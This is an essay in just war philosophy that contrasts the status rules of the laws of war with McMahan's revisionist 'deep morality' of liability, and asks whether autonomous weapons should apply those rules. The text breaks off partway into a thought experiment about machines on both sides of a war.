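# Deep morality or the laws of war: which standard should autonomous weapons apply?

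## What are status rules, and what do revisionists mean by the deep morality of war?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already own a few, such as the Harpy, a drone made by Israel Aerospace Industries. It circles over an area, detects signals from air-defence radars, compares them with a stored library and dives into a transmitter that matches. A person decides where and when to launch it, but nobody chooses which radar it attacks.

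The Harpy attacks equipment, but a weapon that attacked people would need a description of the people it may attack. The obvious source is the laws of war, which mostly sort people by category, so enemy soldiers are targets and civilians are not. Rules like this are called status rules because they make a person targetable or protected according to the category he belongs to, whatever he has done as an individual.

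Many moral philosophers think that status rules misrepresent the morality of killing. On their view, killing someone in war wrongs him unless he is liable, which means that through his own conduct he has lost the right not to be harmed in a given way for a given purpose. Wearing a uniform does not settle whether he is liable. In *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004), Jeff McMahan, the best known of these philosophers, calls the principles that do settle it the "deep" morality of war, as distinct from the laws of war. He and most of his allies still want soldiers to obey the status rules, because a soldier in the field cannot look into the lives of the people he faces. Whether machines should obey them too depends first on what the rules contain and why these philosophers reject them as morality.

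### The legal categories

Lawyers and philosophers separate the rules on resorting to war (*jus ad bellum*) from the rules on conduct within it (*jus in bello*). Status rules are part of *jus in bello*. For wars between states, the fullest written statement of them is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, known as Additional Protocol I, which states adopted in 1977. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes the text. Article 48 requires the warring parties to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and to direct their operations only against military objectives.

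Under Article 43, combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, apart from medical personnel and chaplains. They have a right to take a direct part in hostilities, so an enemy who captures them may not prosecute them merely for fighting. Article 44 requires them to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack, which soldiers ordinarily do by wearing a uniform.

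Article 50 defines civilians by exclusion. According to the ICRC's entry *Civilian person*, a civilian in a war between states is anyone who neither belongs to the armed forces nor takes part in a *levée en masse*, a spontaneous rising of inhabitants against an approaching invader. Article 50(1) adds that in case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian. A targeting system designed to follow this rule would therefore need evidence that someone is a combatant before treating them as one.

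Under two provisions, protection depends on what a person is doing or suffering at the moment of attack, and not only on his category. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 41, nobody may attack a person who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because he is in enemy hands, has clearly shown that he means to surrender, or is too badly wounded or ill to defend himself. He keeps this protection as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Both provisions are much harder to apply than a test of membership.

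The law also provides special protections, including for medical units, which may not be attacked. Under Article 13, a civilian medical unit keeps its protection even if its staff carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. It loses protection only if someone uses it to harm the enemy and a warning goes unheeded. Much of the philosophical debate relies on the simplest status rule, the uniform rule, under which attackers may target members of the enemy's armed forces, marked by uniform, but not civilians. This rule leaves out the special protections.

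Suppose a state invades its neighbour without just cause, and consider three people. The first is a conscripted cook in the invading army who would have gone to prison had he refused to serve, and who has never fired at anyone. The second is a gunner who volunteered for the defending army when the invasion began. The third is a civilian in the invading country who campaigned for the war, wrote speeches for it and pressed ministers until they ordered the invasion.

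This is an easy case under the law. The cook and the gunner belong to the armed forces, so the defenders may kill the cook, even while he is cooking or asleep, and the invaders may kill the gunner. The campaigner is a civilian, and political agitation is not direct participation in hostilities, so nobody may attack him. What the three have done barely affects the result. If the army had hired a civilian contractor to cook the same meals for the same troops, the contractor would have been a civilian, and targeting him would have been unlawful.

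### Walzer's moral equality of combatants

The political theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that the laws of war are broadly morally right as well as useful. He held that soldiers on both sides have an "equal right to kill", whatever they are fighting for. Philosophers call this thesis the moral equality of combatants. In *Just War Theory*, a survey of the dispute, Lazar calls defenders of Walzer's position traditionalists and their critics revisionists.

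Walzer starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to be attacked, and argues that soldiers lose it by becoming dangerous to other people. In *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, Barry and Christie explain how this is meant to apply even to conscripts. On this account, a conscript may have had very few options, but he still let the state make him dangerous, and in doing so he exchanged his immunity from attack for a licence to kill other soldiers. Invaders and defenders threaten each other, so each side loses its immunity against the other, and neither wrongs the other by shooting. Civilians keep their immunity because they threaten nobody.

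But one side started the war, which is a difficulty for this view. Walzer replies that soldiers are responsible only for how they fight, not for the war itself. Governments decide on wars, and they fill their armies by coercion, persuasion and appeals to patriotic duty. An ordinary soldier has little freedom to refuse and little information on which to base a refusal. A soldier who shoots prisoners is responsible for that crime, but not for the invasion.

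The thesis is weaker than it can sound, in two respects. First, according to Barry and Christie, Walzer's right to kill is a privilege, so enemy soldiers have no duty to let themselves be killed and may use force to prevent it. Second, traditionalists need not believe that every soldier who keeps the rules acts well. As McMahan notes in *On the Moral Equality of Combatants*, a traditionalist can agree that a soldier who kills out of hatred acts wrongly. The thesis holds only that the injustice of a soldier's war is not in itself a reason to think he acts wrongly.

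### The revisionist reply

Outside war, hardly anyone thinks that people lose their rights by being dangerous. A police officer who raises her gun to stop a murderer from killing people is dangerous to him, but he has no right to shoot her. Walzer agrees about such cases. He writes that a bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun cannot plead self-defence, because he had no right to be robbing the bank. Walzer also accepts that aggressive war is a crime, so he needs to explain why an invading soldier, unlike the robber, may kill the people who resist him.

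One of his arguments is that soldiers have to fight, whereas nobody had to rob the bank. McMahan answers by distinguishing excuses from justifications. Threats, lies and ignorance may show that a soldier deserves no blame, but they do not make what he does permissible. If someone puts a gun to your head and orders you to kill a stranger, you may have an excellent excuse, but the stranger has not lost his right to life. McMahan grants that compulsion sometimes does make both parties' violence permissible, as when two Roman gladiators each face execution if they refuse to fight. He doubts that armies are often in that position, because commanders almost never threaten to kill most of their own troops, and because an invader's victory, unlike a gladiator's, serves a further unjust aim.

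Ignorance is a slightly stronger defence. On some theories, a person acts permissibly if his action would be right were his reasonable beliefs true, and a soldier may reasonably believe his government when it says its war is just. McMahan doesn't dispute these theories, but he questions whether the soldier's belief is reasonable. How much checking a belief requires depends on what is at stake, and the soldier is deciding whether to kill strangers. McMahan assumes that wars in which neither side has a just cause are more common than wars in which both do, so most soldiers in history have fought without one. A recruit who reflects on that record has grounds for suspicion. This seems right about a volunteer with a free press and time to think, but less obviously right about a nineteen-year-old in a dictatorship. McMahan himself allows that some unjust combatants, his term for soldiers who fight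 without a just cause, could not have known that they lacked one.

Walzer's other thought is that war, unlike robbery, has rules, but rules can limit a wrong without permitting it. McMahan borrows a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose mother was travelling on a Chinese river in the 1930s when bandits held up her boat. They were still robbing her, even though their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property and they let her choose which of two rings to keep.

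Walzer's criterion also has an internal problem. If people forfeit immunity by endangering others, then soldiers in a peacetime army that has not mobilised and plans no war have forfeited nothing, and an invader who opens with a surprise attack on their barracks is killing innocent people. A traditionalist could answer that those soldiers would fight if attacked, but so would many civilians, and the answer would make them targets too. Our cook raises a version of the same difficulty. He is dangerous only in that he helps dangerous people to carry on, and McMahan points out that a doctor who sends wounded soldiers back to the front does the same.

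A last argument concerns proportionality, the requirement that the harm an attack does not be excessive in relation to the good it achieves. Traditionalists usually measure that good by the attack's contribution to victory. McMahan objects that a contribution to victory can weigh against deaths only if the victory is good, and a Nazi victory would have been bad. On this view, soldiers without a just cause cannot meet the requirement, except in the rare cases where they prevent wrongdoing by the other side.

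### Responsibility and liability

McMahan argues that people become liable through moral responsibility for an unjust threat, or for some other wrong that gives the opposing side a just cause, rather than by posing a danger. He supports this with a science-fiction example in which a villain drugs and kidnaps a sleeping woman and implants a device in her brain that forces her to hunt you until she has killed you. She poses an unjust threat but is not morally responsible for it. McMahan holds that she is no more liable than a bystander and that you may not kill her to save yourself, a conclusion he admits is contrary to common sense.

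In the second half of the case, the villain has since had an accident and lies in bed on a respirator, unable to call the woman off. You can shoot her, or you can escape in a car that will start only with the battery that powers his respirator. He no longer poses a threat, but if you must kill one of them, it seems it should be him, because he is the reason anyone has to die. Posing an unjust threat is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for liability. The first half of the case is weaker, because many people would shoot the woman with great regret but not think they had wronged her.

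The gunner threatens people, but he does so in justified defence against an unjust attack. On this account, he has therefore lost no rights, and the invaders wrong him if they kill him. McMahan calls him a just combatant.

A person can be liable in this sense without being guilty. For McMahan, a careful driver whose car goes out of control through no fault of hers is responsible for the danger she creates, because she chose to drive and driving carries a known risk. Liability also differs from deserving harm. In a later essay, *Laws of War*, McMahan explains that if someone deserves harm, there is a reason to inflict it regardless of the consequences, but a person is liable only if harming him serves some further purpose, such as preventing a wrong or compensating a victim.

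Because responsibility requires so little, McMahan thinks virtually all unjust combatants are responsible enough to be liable to attack. He includes soldiers who are asleep or in rear areas, since he sees them as taking part in one continuing attack with many phases. Excuses reduce their liability without removing it, and the less liable they are, the less harm it is proportionate to do to them. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq fought to keep Kuwait. He judges that coalition forces could do whatever was necessary to stop the Republican Guard, a well-paid volunteer elite. The regime had forced poor conscripts into the desert by threatening them and their families, and he thinks the coalition may have had to accept extra risks to spare them, much as soldiers do to spare civilians.

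The cook is closer to those conscripts than to the Republican Guard. Nobody has put a device in his brain, and he could have gone to prison instead of serving, so on McMahan's view he is weakly liable. Barry and Christie hold that unjust combatants who are not culpable are not liable at all, which would include the cook if his excuse is good enough. Their view restores some of the equality between combatants that McMahan rejected, since a blameless invader and a defender may have the same moral standing, but neither has forfeited any rights.

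If responsibility without blame is enough for liability, a frightened conscript can forfeit his life by taking the less terrible of two options. If blame is needed, a just army will regularly kill people who have kept their right to life, and that killing needs a justification. Barry and Christie report two attempts to provide one by appeal to the soldier's membership in a group. Noam Zohar argues that in war a nation confronts a nation, so an innocent soldier may be killed as part of a collective aggressor. Saba Bazargan argues that a soldier who takes on a role in an unjust common project is complicit in it, even if he contributes nothing. On this view, a cook whose meals never reached the front would be liable.

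Revisionists also think it can be permissible to attack some civilians, whom status rules protect. In 1954 executives of the United Fruit Company persuaded the American government to organise a coup in Guatemala, and the new regime returned land that the old one had nationalised. McMahan thinks the executives bore at least as much responsibility for the killing as the soldiers did. If attacking the executives would have prevented the coup as effectively as attacking the soldiers, he thinks it would have been permissible and perhaps preferable.

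Critics object that this could justify killing voters and taxpayers, who also bear some responsibility for what their state does. McMahan replies that proportionality depends on the gravity of the threat, the harm inflicted, and the target's degree of responsibility. Ordinary citizens bear so little responsibility, and contribute so little, that attacking them militarily would be wholly disproportionate. This answers the objection about voters, but the committed campaigner falls somewhere between them and the executives. His liability also depends on timing. Once the army has crossed the border, his work may be done and killing him might stop nothing. In that case he is not liable to be killed, however responsible he is for the war.

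| | Conscripted cook, invading army | Volunteer gunner, defending army | Civilian who campaigned for the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of war, and Walzer | Open to attack | Open to attack | Protected |
| McMahan | Liable, to a low degree | Not liable | Possibly more responsible than the cook; liable only if harming him would help to avert the wrong |
| Barry and Christie | Not liable if blameless | Not liable | Not discussed |

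Law and deep morality differ most over the gunner. The law exposes him to attack on the same terms as the cook, although he is the only one of the three with no share in the wrong. For the cook, the two standards may differ only over how much care his attackers owe him, unless Barry and Christie are right. The standards may treat the campaigner the same in practice, but for different reasons. The law protects him because he is a civilian, while deep morality protects him, when it does, because killing him would be useless or disproportionate.

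### Two standards, and a machine

These arguments are not proposals to prosecute the invaders' infantry or to legalize attacks on newspaper offices. McMahan regards the laws of war as conventions meant to limit the savagery of war, and he expects them to diverge from deep morality as long as both sides believe they are in the right. Lazar observes that most revisionists are revisionists only about morality, though he counts David Rodin among those who would also change the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what the laws of war should be from what people morally ought to do, and notes that too little attention has gone to what they should do, all things considered, when law and morality conflict.

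Revisionists have mostly asked that further question about soldiers, but an autonomous weapon could also be given the uniform rule. If the defenders launch it, it attacks the cook; if the invaders launch it, it attacks the gunner. In either case it spares the campaigner. It applies the rule mechanically, detecting preset features without judging whether the rule fits the case. Its camera can detect a uniform, but not that the man wearing it had to choose between the army and prison. The soldier who kills the cook usually has no more information than the camera provides, and revisionists still tell him to follow the rule. Is that because the rule is a good one to follow, in which case anything that can follow it accurately may do so, or does their advice assume that a human is following it?

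## Why do revisionists tell soldiers to follow the status rules?

Most revisionists would keep the law that lets the invaders kill the gunner, although they think it permits a wrong. They therefore accept status rules that diverge from deep morality. McMahan has defended this concession most fully, beginning with the difference between law and morality.

In *Laws of War*, McMahan describes law as an artefact that people consciously design to serve certain purposes. He thinks people mostly discover morality and cannot redesign it when it is inconvenient. A law can therefore be good even if it permits wrongs. For example, legislators may be right to enact a statute of limitations even though it lets some guilty people go free. Some wrongs are legal because they are too minor to punish, but killing is not minor, so the legal permission to kill the gunner needs a different defence.

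The permission also looks odd beside the rest of the law. Domestic law lets a victim use force against an attacker but does not let the attacker fight back. Likewise, under the law on resorting to war, a state may defend itself against aggression, but the aggressor may not claim self-defence against the resistance. Only the rules on conduct within war treat the two sides alike. The reason is partly historical. By the nineteenth century states had a recognised legal power to go to war as a matter of policy, and in 1906 the lawyer Amos Hershey wrote that, in purely legal terms, wars are neither just nor unjust. The United Nations Charter of 1945 took most of that power away, but the rules on conduct stayed neutral. McMahan considers five possible justifications for their neutrality and rejects four.

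### Four explanations that McMahan rejects

The simplest explanation is that soldiers consent. Perhaps a soldier who puts on a uniform agrees that enemy soldiers may shoot at him, as a boxer agrees that his opponent may hit him. Both sides would then have the same right to kill because both had given the same permission. McMahan's counterexample is a young Pole who rushes to enlist when he hears that the Nazis have invaded. It seems absurd to say that he thereby gives the Nazis permission to kill him. He knows that the uniform makes him a target, but he may wear it to draw attacks away from civilians, as a parent might draw a predator away from her child. He is upholding a convention that keeps some of the killing away from civilians, not consenting to what the Nazis do to him under it.

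McMahan then supposes that the uniform did signify consent. A Pole who refused on principle to consent to any part of the invasion would have to fight without one. The law treats people who fight in disguise as unlawful combatants, so it would condemn the only honourable course open to him. Nor does consent always make killing permissible. If a villain slanders a man and provokes him into a duel, and the man holds his fire from a sense of honour, the villain still wrongs him by shooting him. McMahan allows that consent might make killing permissible in a war fought entirely by mercenaries. Later writers, including Yitzhak Benbaji, have replaced actual consent with a hypothetical contract between soldiers, and these examples do not apply to that argument.

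McMahan also rejects Walzer's explanation that soldiers lose their immunity by endangering one another. He argues that people outside war do not lose their rights in this way, and that the explanation would give soldiers who carry out an aggression a right of self-defence that their state lacks.

Collectivists reply that states wage war and soldiers are only their instruments. On this view, the injustice of a war belongs to the state and its leaders, and soldiers act permissibly if they fight by the rules. McMahan objects that nobody has explained how forming a state could give people permission to treat outsiders in ways that would otherwise wrong them. If it could, the permission should extend to their leaders as well, and aggression would be permissible too. Millions of soldiers died fighting Nazi Germany, and he finds it absurd to hold only an abstract state responsible for their deaths,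 or only a handful of leaders, most of whom never killed anyone themselves.

Rule consequentialists hold that the morality of war consists of whichever rules work best in practice, and that simple, neutral rules work best. McMahan asks how they would measure success, since harm to innocent people may matter more than harm to aggressors. He also asks what happens to a person's right to life when a war begins. If war had its own morality, people would need to know exactly when a state of war existed to know whether a killing was murder. Lawyers have to draw such a line, but McMahan doubts that basic morality contains one. He thinks war differs from other violent conflicts mainly in scale.

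He rejects rule consequentialism only as an account of morality. His own defence of the law relies heavily on consequences, but he denies that a law's good consequences can make it morally permissible to kill an innocent person.

### The explanation he accepts

McMahan's explanation is that people in war are badly placed to find out what morality requires, above all whether their side has a just cause, and that no institution can correct them. In *The Sources and Status of Just War Principles* (2007), he works through the choices this leaves for anyone drafting the law.

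McMahan concludes that the only feasible law permits both sides to fight. If the law permitted only the defenders to kill, the invaders would claim that permission for themselves, and the prohibition would restrain nobody. People tend to trust their own government and distrust foreign ones, so most soldiers on both sides believe that their war is just. Those who suspect it is unjust mostly keep fighting and say that it is just. If the law instead forbade everyone to kill enemy soldiers, the invaders would ignore it, and the defenders would lose their legal right to resist.

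For civilians, the same reasoning leads to the opposite result. Suppose the law let soldiers kill civilians who bore heavy responsibility for an unjust war, when killing them would do enough good. The defenders might then have a lawful reason to kill the campaigner. But the invaders would use the exception against innocent people, and the defenders would be tempted to stretch it. McMahan argues that denying the exception to the invaders matters more than giving it to the defenders on the rare occasions when they would be entitled to it. He compares this to a general ban on guns. Such a ban would sometimes leave an innocent person without the best means of defence, but if the police enforced it well, every innocent person would be safer overall. The ban on killing civilians also hinders a just army fairly little. In a passage of *Killing in War* that the philosopher Otsuka examines in *Licensed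 to Kill* (2011), McMahan observes that just combatants can generally fight effectively without intentionally killing civilians.

Revisionists therefore give different reasons for the two halves of the uniform rule. The law permits attacks on soldiers because banning them would be useless or unjust, and it forbids attacks on civilians because soldiers would abuse permission to make them.

Some revisionists think this compromise is wrong because it lets the invaders kill the gunner in the hope of reducing wrongful killing overall. In *The Morality and Law of War*, Lazar retells David Rodin's example of a society whose majority sacrifices one member of an ethnic minority every year. Whenever the authorities prevent the sacrifice, the majority murders more members of the minority. Rodin expects us to agree that the authorities should not legalise the sacrifice, even to save lives.

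McMahan replies that legally permitting a wrong is very different from committing one to prevent others, because the lawmaker only creates conditions in which people will violate fewer rights, though he admits that more needs saying. Lazar adds that nobody knows in advance which soldiers will face an unjust enemy, and that soldiers, unlike the sacrificial victim, are armed and often threatening. He does not think this fully answers Rodin, but he thinks Rodin's alternative, a law that permits soldiers to kill only people who are liable, is worse. Such a law would either specify every permissible killing, which would make it impossibly complex, or order soldiers to kill only the liable, which would give them no guidance.

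### Five grounds

McMahan gives several reasons for soldiers to follow the status rules, and other writers add more. Five are worth separating because they support different parts of the rules and different changes would undermine each one.

Soldiers lack evidence about individuals. A defender who sees an enemy cook through a rifle sight knows almost nothing about whether the cook is liable to be killed, but he can see the uniform, so he can follow a rule about uniforms. If soldiers could also target civilians they judged liable, their mistakes would probably be worse. Even well-meaning soldiers fighting for a just cause would sometimes kill civilians who were not responsible enough to be liable, or kill too many bystanders in reaching one who was.

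But a defender who cannot tell which invaders are liable might also conclude that he should not shoot. Lazar turns this point against revisionists with his responsibility dilemma. If a small share of responsibility is enough for liability, nearly all the invaders are liable, but so are many civilians who paid for the war or supported it. If liability requires a large share, civilians are not liable, but neither are many invading soldiers. Defenders would then inevitably kill people who had kept their right to life. Revisionists hardly ever allow intentional killing of that kind, so they would have to oppose nearly all real wars. McMahan's reply to the objection about voters and taxpayers protects most civilians, but a blameless conscript who never fires a shot may not be much more responsible than they are. The lack of evidence therefore explains why soldiers need a rule based on something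 visible, but it does not show that the rule's permission to kill is justified.

No accepted authority rules on whose cause is just. Within a state, people take care to find out what they may do because the law is fairly definite and courts can punish them for getting it wrong. McMahan points out that soldiers have no comparable source of guidance. No court is both legally entitled and competent to determine whether a war is just, certainly not while soldiers are fighting it, so each side judges its own case. This supports treating the cook and the gunner alike, but it has no bearing on whether the law should also treat the cook like a volunteer in his own army, since the cook and the volunteer fight for the same cause.

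A side that the law denies any rights has less reason for restraint. If an invading soldier became a criminal by firing his first shot, he would have less to lose by shooting prisoners and good reason not to surrender. Otsuka reports that McMahan argues against punishing unjust combatants for fighting, partly because they would be reluctant to surrender and partly because an unjust side that won would punish the soldiers who had resisted it. Rodin objects that claims about the consequences of such laws are speculative. McMahan claims only that there are good reasons to believe an asymmetrical law would at present produce more injustice. That is a modest claim to weigh against the gunner's right to life, though Rodin has not shown that his own proposal would do better.

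The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Deep Morality and the Laws of War* that the rules must be simple enough to apply amid fear, confusion and violence. McMahan, in a passage that Lazar quotes, similarly writes that law exists partly so that soldiers need not rely on moral judgement "in conditions that are highly unconducive to rational reflection". This problem is separate from the lack of evidence, because even a defender with a complete file on every man in the opposing trench could not weigh their excuses in the few seconds before they fired at him. He could apply the uniform rule in that time. Other parts of the law are harder to apply, such as the rule on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, so the need for simplicity cannot explain all of the law.

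The last reason is that punishing frightened or deceived people for defending themselves is unfair. An invading conscript who fires back at the gunner may be there only because his government lied to him and threatened him. McMahan accepts part of this. He says that even if armies trained soldiers to think about the justice of wars, it would be an unfair burden to make them legally answerable for it without better guidance than they now have. But according to Otsuka, McMahan's reasons against punishing them are mostly practical, and include the number of trials that a proper process would require.

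Otsuka thinks this is incomplete. He doubts that most people would have wanted to prosecute ordinary German soldiers for homicide after 1945 if those soldiers had followed the rules of war, even if punishment would deter future aggression, would not prolong wars, and would fall only on people who deserved some blame. He argues that excuses alone cannot explain this reluctance, because we punish terrorists and soldiers who commit war crimes even when their excuses are as good or better. His explanation is that the German soldiers had a morally justified legal licence to fight.

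This is a good reason not to punish soldiers once the law has given them a licence, but it cannot be a reason to give them that licence in the first place. The reason for that has to be their fear and ignorance, which vary in degree. They are strong reasons to spare the cook but weak ones to spare a well-informed volunteer.

### The limits of the concession

McMahan says that just combatants have a moral permission to fight that the law also recognises, whereas the concession gives unjust combatants a permission to kill that is "legal and conventional only". On this view, an invader who kills the gunner commits no crime but still wrongs him.

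According to Lazar, McMahan holds that soldiers should follow morality where it forbids what the law permits or requires what the law forbids. An invader who realises that his war is unjust, for example, should not shoot the gunner. But where the law forbids something that morality merely permits, soldiers should obey the law, so the defenders should spare the campaigner even if killing him would not be wrong.

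McMahan hopes that soldiers will come to see the permission as a mere convention. Soldiers who believe they may fight in any war as long as they keep the rules have little reason to ask whether the war is just, and governments might hesitate to fight unjust wars if they expected many soldiers to refuse. But McMahan concedes that it would probably do more harm than good if soldiers also came to see the ban on killing civilians as a concession to human weakness. He does not want to hide its status, but to persuade people that the ban serves everyone's long-term interest, as he thinks they have come to see with poison gas, and to remind them that most attacks on civilians are wrong in any case. This may be enough for a soldier who has time to think, but it is less likely to restrain one who is convinced that the civilian in front of him is an exception.

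Otsuka thinks the gap between legal and moral permission is narrower than McMahan allows. If a morally justified law licenses a soldier to kill, other people have a moral duty not to punish him for it, and to that extent he has a moral right. Otsuka also observes that we compensate people wrongly convicted in a fair trial, which acknowledges that the punishment wronged them, while nobody thinks that enemies who kept the rules owe compensation to the just combatants they wounded. He takes this as some evidence that the wounding did not violate those combatants' rights. The evidence is weak, because people who have grown up with the laws of war may have absorbed their assumptions, which is the confusion McMahan complains of. Otsuka does not defend full moral equality between soldiers, and he agrees that a German conscript who understood what his side was doing should have deserted, sabotaged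 the war effort or at least done as little harm as he could.

The concession is also provisional. McMahan proposes an impartial international court that would rule on the justice of wars during them, and ideally before they began. If its judgments became about as reliable as those of a domestic criminal court, states could make it illegal to fight in an unjust war, and soldiers could no longer plead that they had no way of knowing their war was unjust. McMahan expects problems, such as keeping the court impartial and deciding what a soldier should do when its ruling conflicts with his own country's law. Still, he thinks the reasons for following some of the present rules will diminish, and perhaps disappear, as people remove the obstacles.

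The court would remove only some of them. It could tell the invaders that they have no right to kill the gunner, but it could not tell the defenders whether the cook had a real choice about joining the army, and its rulings would not make anyone calmer under fire. The defenders would still need a simple rule about whom to shoot, most obviously that they may shoot anyone in the invaders' uniform. So a court might end the legal equality of the two sides and still leave each defender following a status rule.

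### Why obey the rules?

Even if these are the best laws to have, it does not follow that a soldier should obey them when he could do better by disobeying. Lazar finds two arguments in McMahan for obedience, at least to the prohibitions. One is that soldiers should defer to the law because their own judgement is unreliable in battle. Lazar objects that McMahan allows exceptions, so a soldier would have to use his own judgement to tell whether he was facing one. This objection seems too quick, because a soldier can accept that there are exceptions without checking for one every time he acts, just as a driver who would run a red light to let an ambulance through does not reconsider the rule at every junction.

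The other argument is that breaches encourage further breaches. If the defenders kill the campaigner, the invaders may retaliate against civilians who have done nothing. Lazar answers that this argument leaves soldiers free to break the law in secret, or when the enemy cannot retaliate. It may also require soldiers to give up a chance of saving their own lives because of what other people might do later. He adds that soldiers have duties to protect their comrades, so morality may require them to kill a liable civilian if that would save their comrades. McMahan ranks moral requirements above the law, so on his own view the soldier should then disobey the law.

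Other philosophers' accounts might better explain why the rules bind. George Mavrodes, in *Conventions and the Morality of War* (1975), compares the immunity of noncombatants with the rules of the road. Nobody has a moral duty to drive on the left until that is the convention, but once it is, a driver who ignores it endangers people and acts wrongly. Mavrodes thinks the duty not to attack noncombatants likewise exists because of a convention that limits the damage wars do. This explains how a rule can bind soldiers even if there is no deep moral difference between the people it protects and the people it exposes. But it makes the duty depend on whether others keep the convention, and a child's right not to be bombed doesn't seem to lapse when they stop. McMahan takes a similar view, but only of some prisoners. He thinks captured unjust combatants whose survival endangers their captors have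 only a conventional right to live, which they would lose if their own side repudiated the agreement. Captured just combatants, in his view, also have a moral right to live, which no breach by their own side can remove.

Henry Shue objects to treating the laws of war as second best. He argues that war involves so much violence that the rules of ordinary life cannot govern it, and that the best rules for war are those that minimise the suffering it causes. In his view these rules are the whole morality of war, with no deeper standard behind them. Lazar replies that this confuses the lawmaker's point of view with the soldier's. Lawmakers can reason that, since some people will fight unjust wars anyway, the law should limit the damage they do. But a soldier who is fighting unjustly cannot take his own wrongdoing as given and merely limit the damage. He should stop fighting, and Lazar notes that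 Shue admits this.

Lazar and Valentini, in *Proxy Battles in Just War Theory*, trace the dispute to an older one in political philosophy. John Rawls thought that principles of justice apply first to institutions, such as a country's tax system, and only indirectly to individuals. G. A. Cohen thought that they apply directly to what individuals do. Like Rawls, Shue starts with institutions, asking which ones should govern war, whereas McMahan starts from what one person may do to another and designs the law afterwards. Lazar and Valentini find that both camps recommend largely the same laws, although Shue wants to minimise all harm and McMahan only wrongful harm. They argue that Shue still has to explain why a set of institutions should override something as weighty as the ordinary prohibition on killing innocent people.

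In *Deep Morality and the Laws of War*, Waldron also defends the law's standing, but his concern is that the laws of war are not robust and that criticism may weaken them without putting anything effective in their place. He also thinks critics easily exaggerate how far the rules are "merely" conventional. This is a problem for McMahan's hope of changing how soldiers see the permission to kill, since he wants them to lose their reverence for that half of the uniform rule and keep it for the other.

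Janina Dill is more pessimistic than McMahan about bringing the law closer to deep morality. In *Should International Law Ensure the Moral Acceptability of War?* (2013), she argues that the difficulty comes from war itself and not only from the lack of institutions. Soldiers have to choose between actions that may each violate somebody's rights, and they usually cannot tell which would violate fewer. If she is right, a law that guides soldiers in battle could reduce the wrongs they commit, but no court could produce one that prevented them all, even if soldiers obeyed it perfectly.

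Adil Haque's account is the closest to deep morality. In *Law and Morality at War* (2017), he draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that a rule has authority over someone if following it helps him act on the reasons he already has better than his own judgement would. A patient, for example, usually does better by taking the dose on the label than by choosing one himself. Soldiers already have strong reasons not to kill people who are not liable to be killed, so on this view the law binds them if they kill fewer such people by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. They obey the law because they care about individual liability and would judge it badly on their own.

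Lazar considers an argument of this kind for the ban on attacking civilians. He objects that it works only if few civilians are liable, which brings back the responsibility dilemma. But a soldier who wanted to kill only liable civilians would have to identify them, and also be right that killing them would be useful and proportionate. Such a soldier could easily do worse than if he followed the ban, even if liable civilians were fairly common.

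Raz's test gives less support to the permission to kill soldiers. An invader who uses it to shoot the gunner acts worse, by the standards of deep morality, than one who refuses to fight. A defender may do better to follow the uniform rule than to guess which invaders are liable, but only because he would otherwise have to guess. On Raz's view, a rule's authority depends on who is following it and how well he would do without it, so a rule that binds a frightened recruit need not bind a machine, or a person with better information and more time.

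## Do the reasons for soldiers to follow status rules extend to machines?

The advice that revisionists give soldiers suggests an argument in favour of autonomous weapons:

1. Soldiers may rely on status rules, although the rules sometimes lead them to kill people who are not liable.
2. What matters is that someone or something follows the rules accurately.
3. A machine can follow the rules accurately.
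4. Therefore machines may rely on status rules too.

Something close to this permissive argument is common outside philosophy. Eggert (2022), in *Handle With Care*, quotes the roboticist Ron Arkin, who wrote in 2009 that autonomous weapons "must be constrained to adhere to the same laws as humans" or stay off the battlefield. She also reports that several states, including the United States, Russia and India, resisted talks on a new treaty because they considered existing law sufficient.

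Step 3 is open to doubt. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry*, finds it hard to see how a machine could ever judge whether a person is a legitimate target. He still assumes that it can, so that he can ask whether programming a machine to kill people would be wrong even if it always chose its targets correctly. Under that assumption, the argument depends on step 2.

The word "may" has two meanings in step 1. When revisionists say the defenders may shoot the cook, they mean that the uniform rule is the best guide the defenders have. When they say the invaders may shoot the gunner, they mean only that the law should not punish the shot, since they think it wrongs him. The argument cannot justify more for machines than for soldiers, so an invader who sends a machine to kill the gunner still wrongs him. It remains open whether the law should permit this as it permits the rifle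 shot, and whether the defenders should let a machine use the rule they use themselves.

### Eggert's objection

Eggert, a philosopher, rejects step 2. She agrees there are good reasons for a law that lets soldiers kill people who have done nothing to lose their rights, but she thinks those reasons are specific to soldiers.

Eggert first argues that an army could obey the laws of war perfectly and still kill wrongfully on a massive scale. Russian soldiers in Ukraine have the same legal permission to shoot at Ukrainian soldiers as Ukrainian soldiers have to shoot at them. They may also lawfully kill Ukrainian civilians as an unintended side effect of an attack, if the deaths are not excessive relative to the military advantage they expect. Eggert calls this morally absurd, because no harm is proportionate to an unjust goal.

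The law permits it, in Eggert's account, because human beings face the obstacles McMahan describes, such as uncertainty about whose cause is just and which enemies have kept their rights. Some soldiers also fight under threat, and others believe lies, like the Russian soldiers who thought they were going to liberate Ukrainians from fascists. If such people are blameless, she argues, it would be unfair to forbid them to defend their lives.

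None of this describes a robot, which cannot be innocent or culpable and does not experience the battlefield as a frightened or confused person does. The law makes allowances for people because their circumstances make it so difficult to do the right thing. A robot does not have that struggle, so Eggert sees no reason to make the same allowance for it. She concludes that we should judge an autonomous weapon by whether it would spare people who have a right not to be harmed, rather than by whether it obeys the laws of war. This might require a stricter law for machines than for soldiers.

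Eggert's objection would apply even to an autonomous weapon that never made a legal mistake, so it does not depend on whether the machines would break the law, as many opponents fear. It also does not depend on whether death by algorithm is an affront to human dignity, as others think. Eggert leaves open whether states should ban these weapons altogether.

### Twenty deaths

To separate the parts of this objection, suppose that both sides in a war send out faultless machines that attack only uniformed enemy soldiers and spare anyone wounded or surrendering. Each side's machines kill ten people. None of the just side's soldiers is liable to be killed, but 80% of the unjust side's soldiers are. The other 20% are conscripts with very good excuses.

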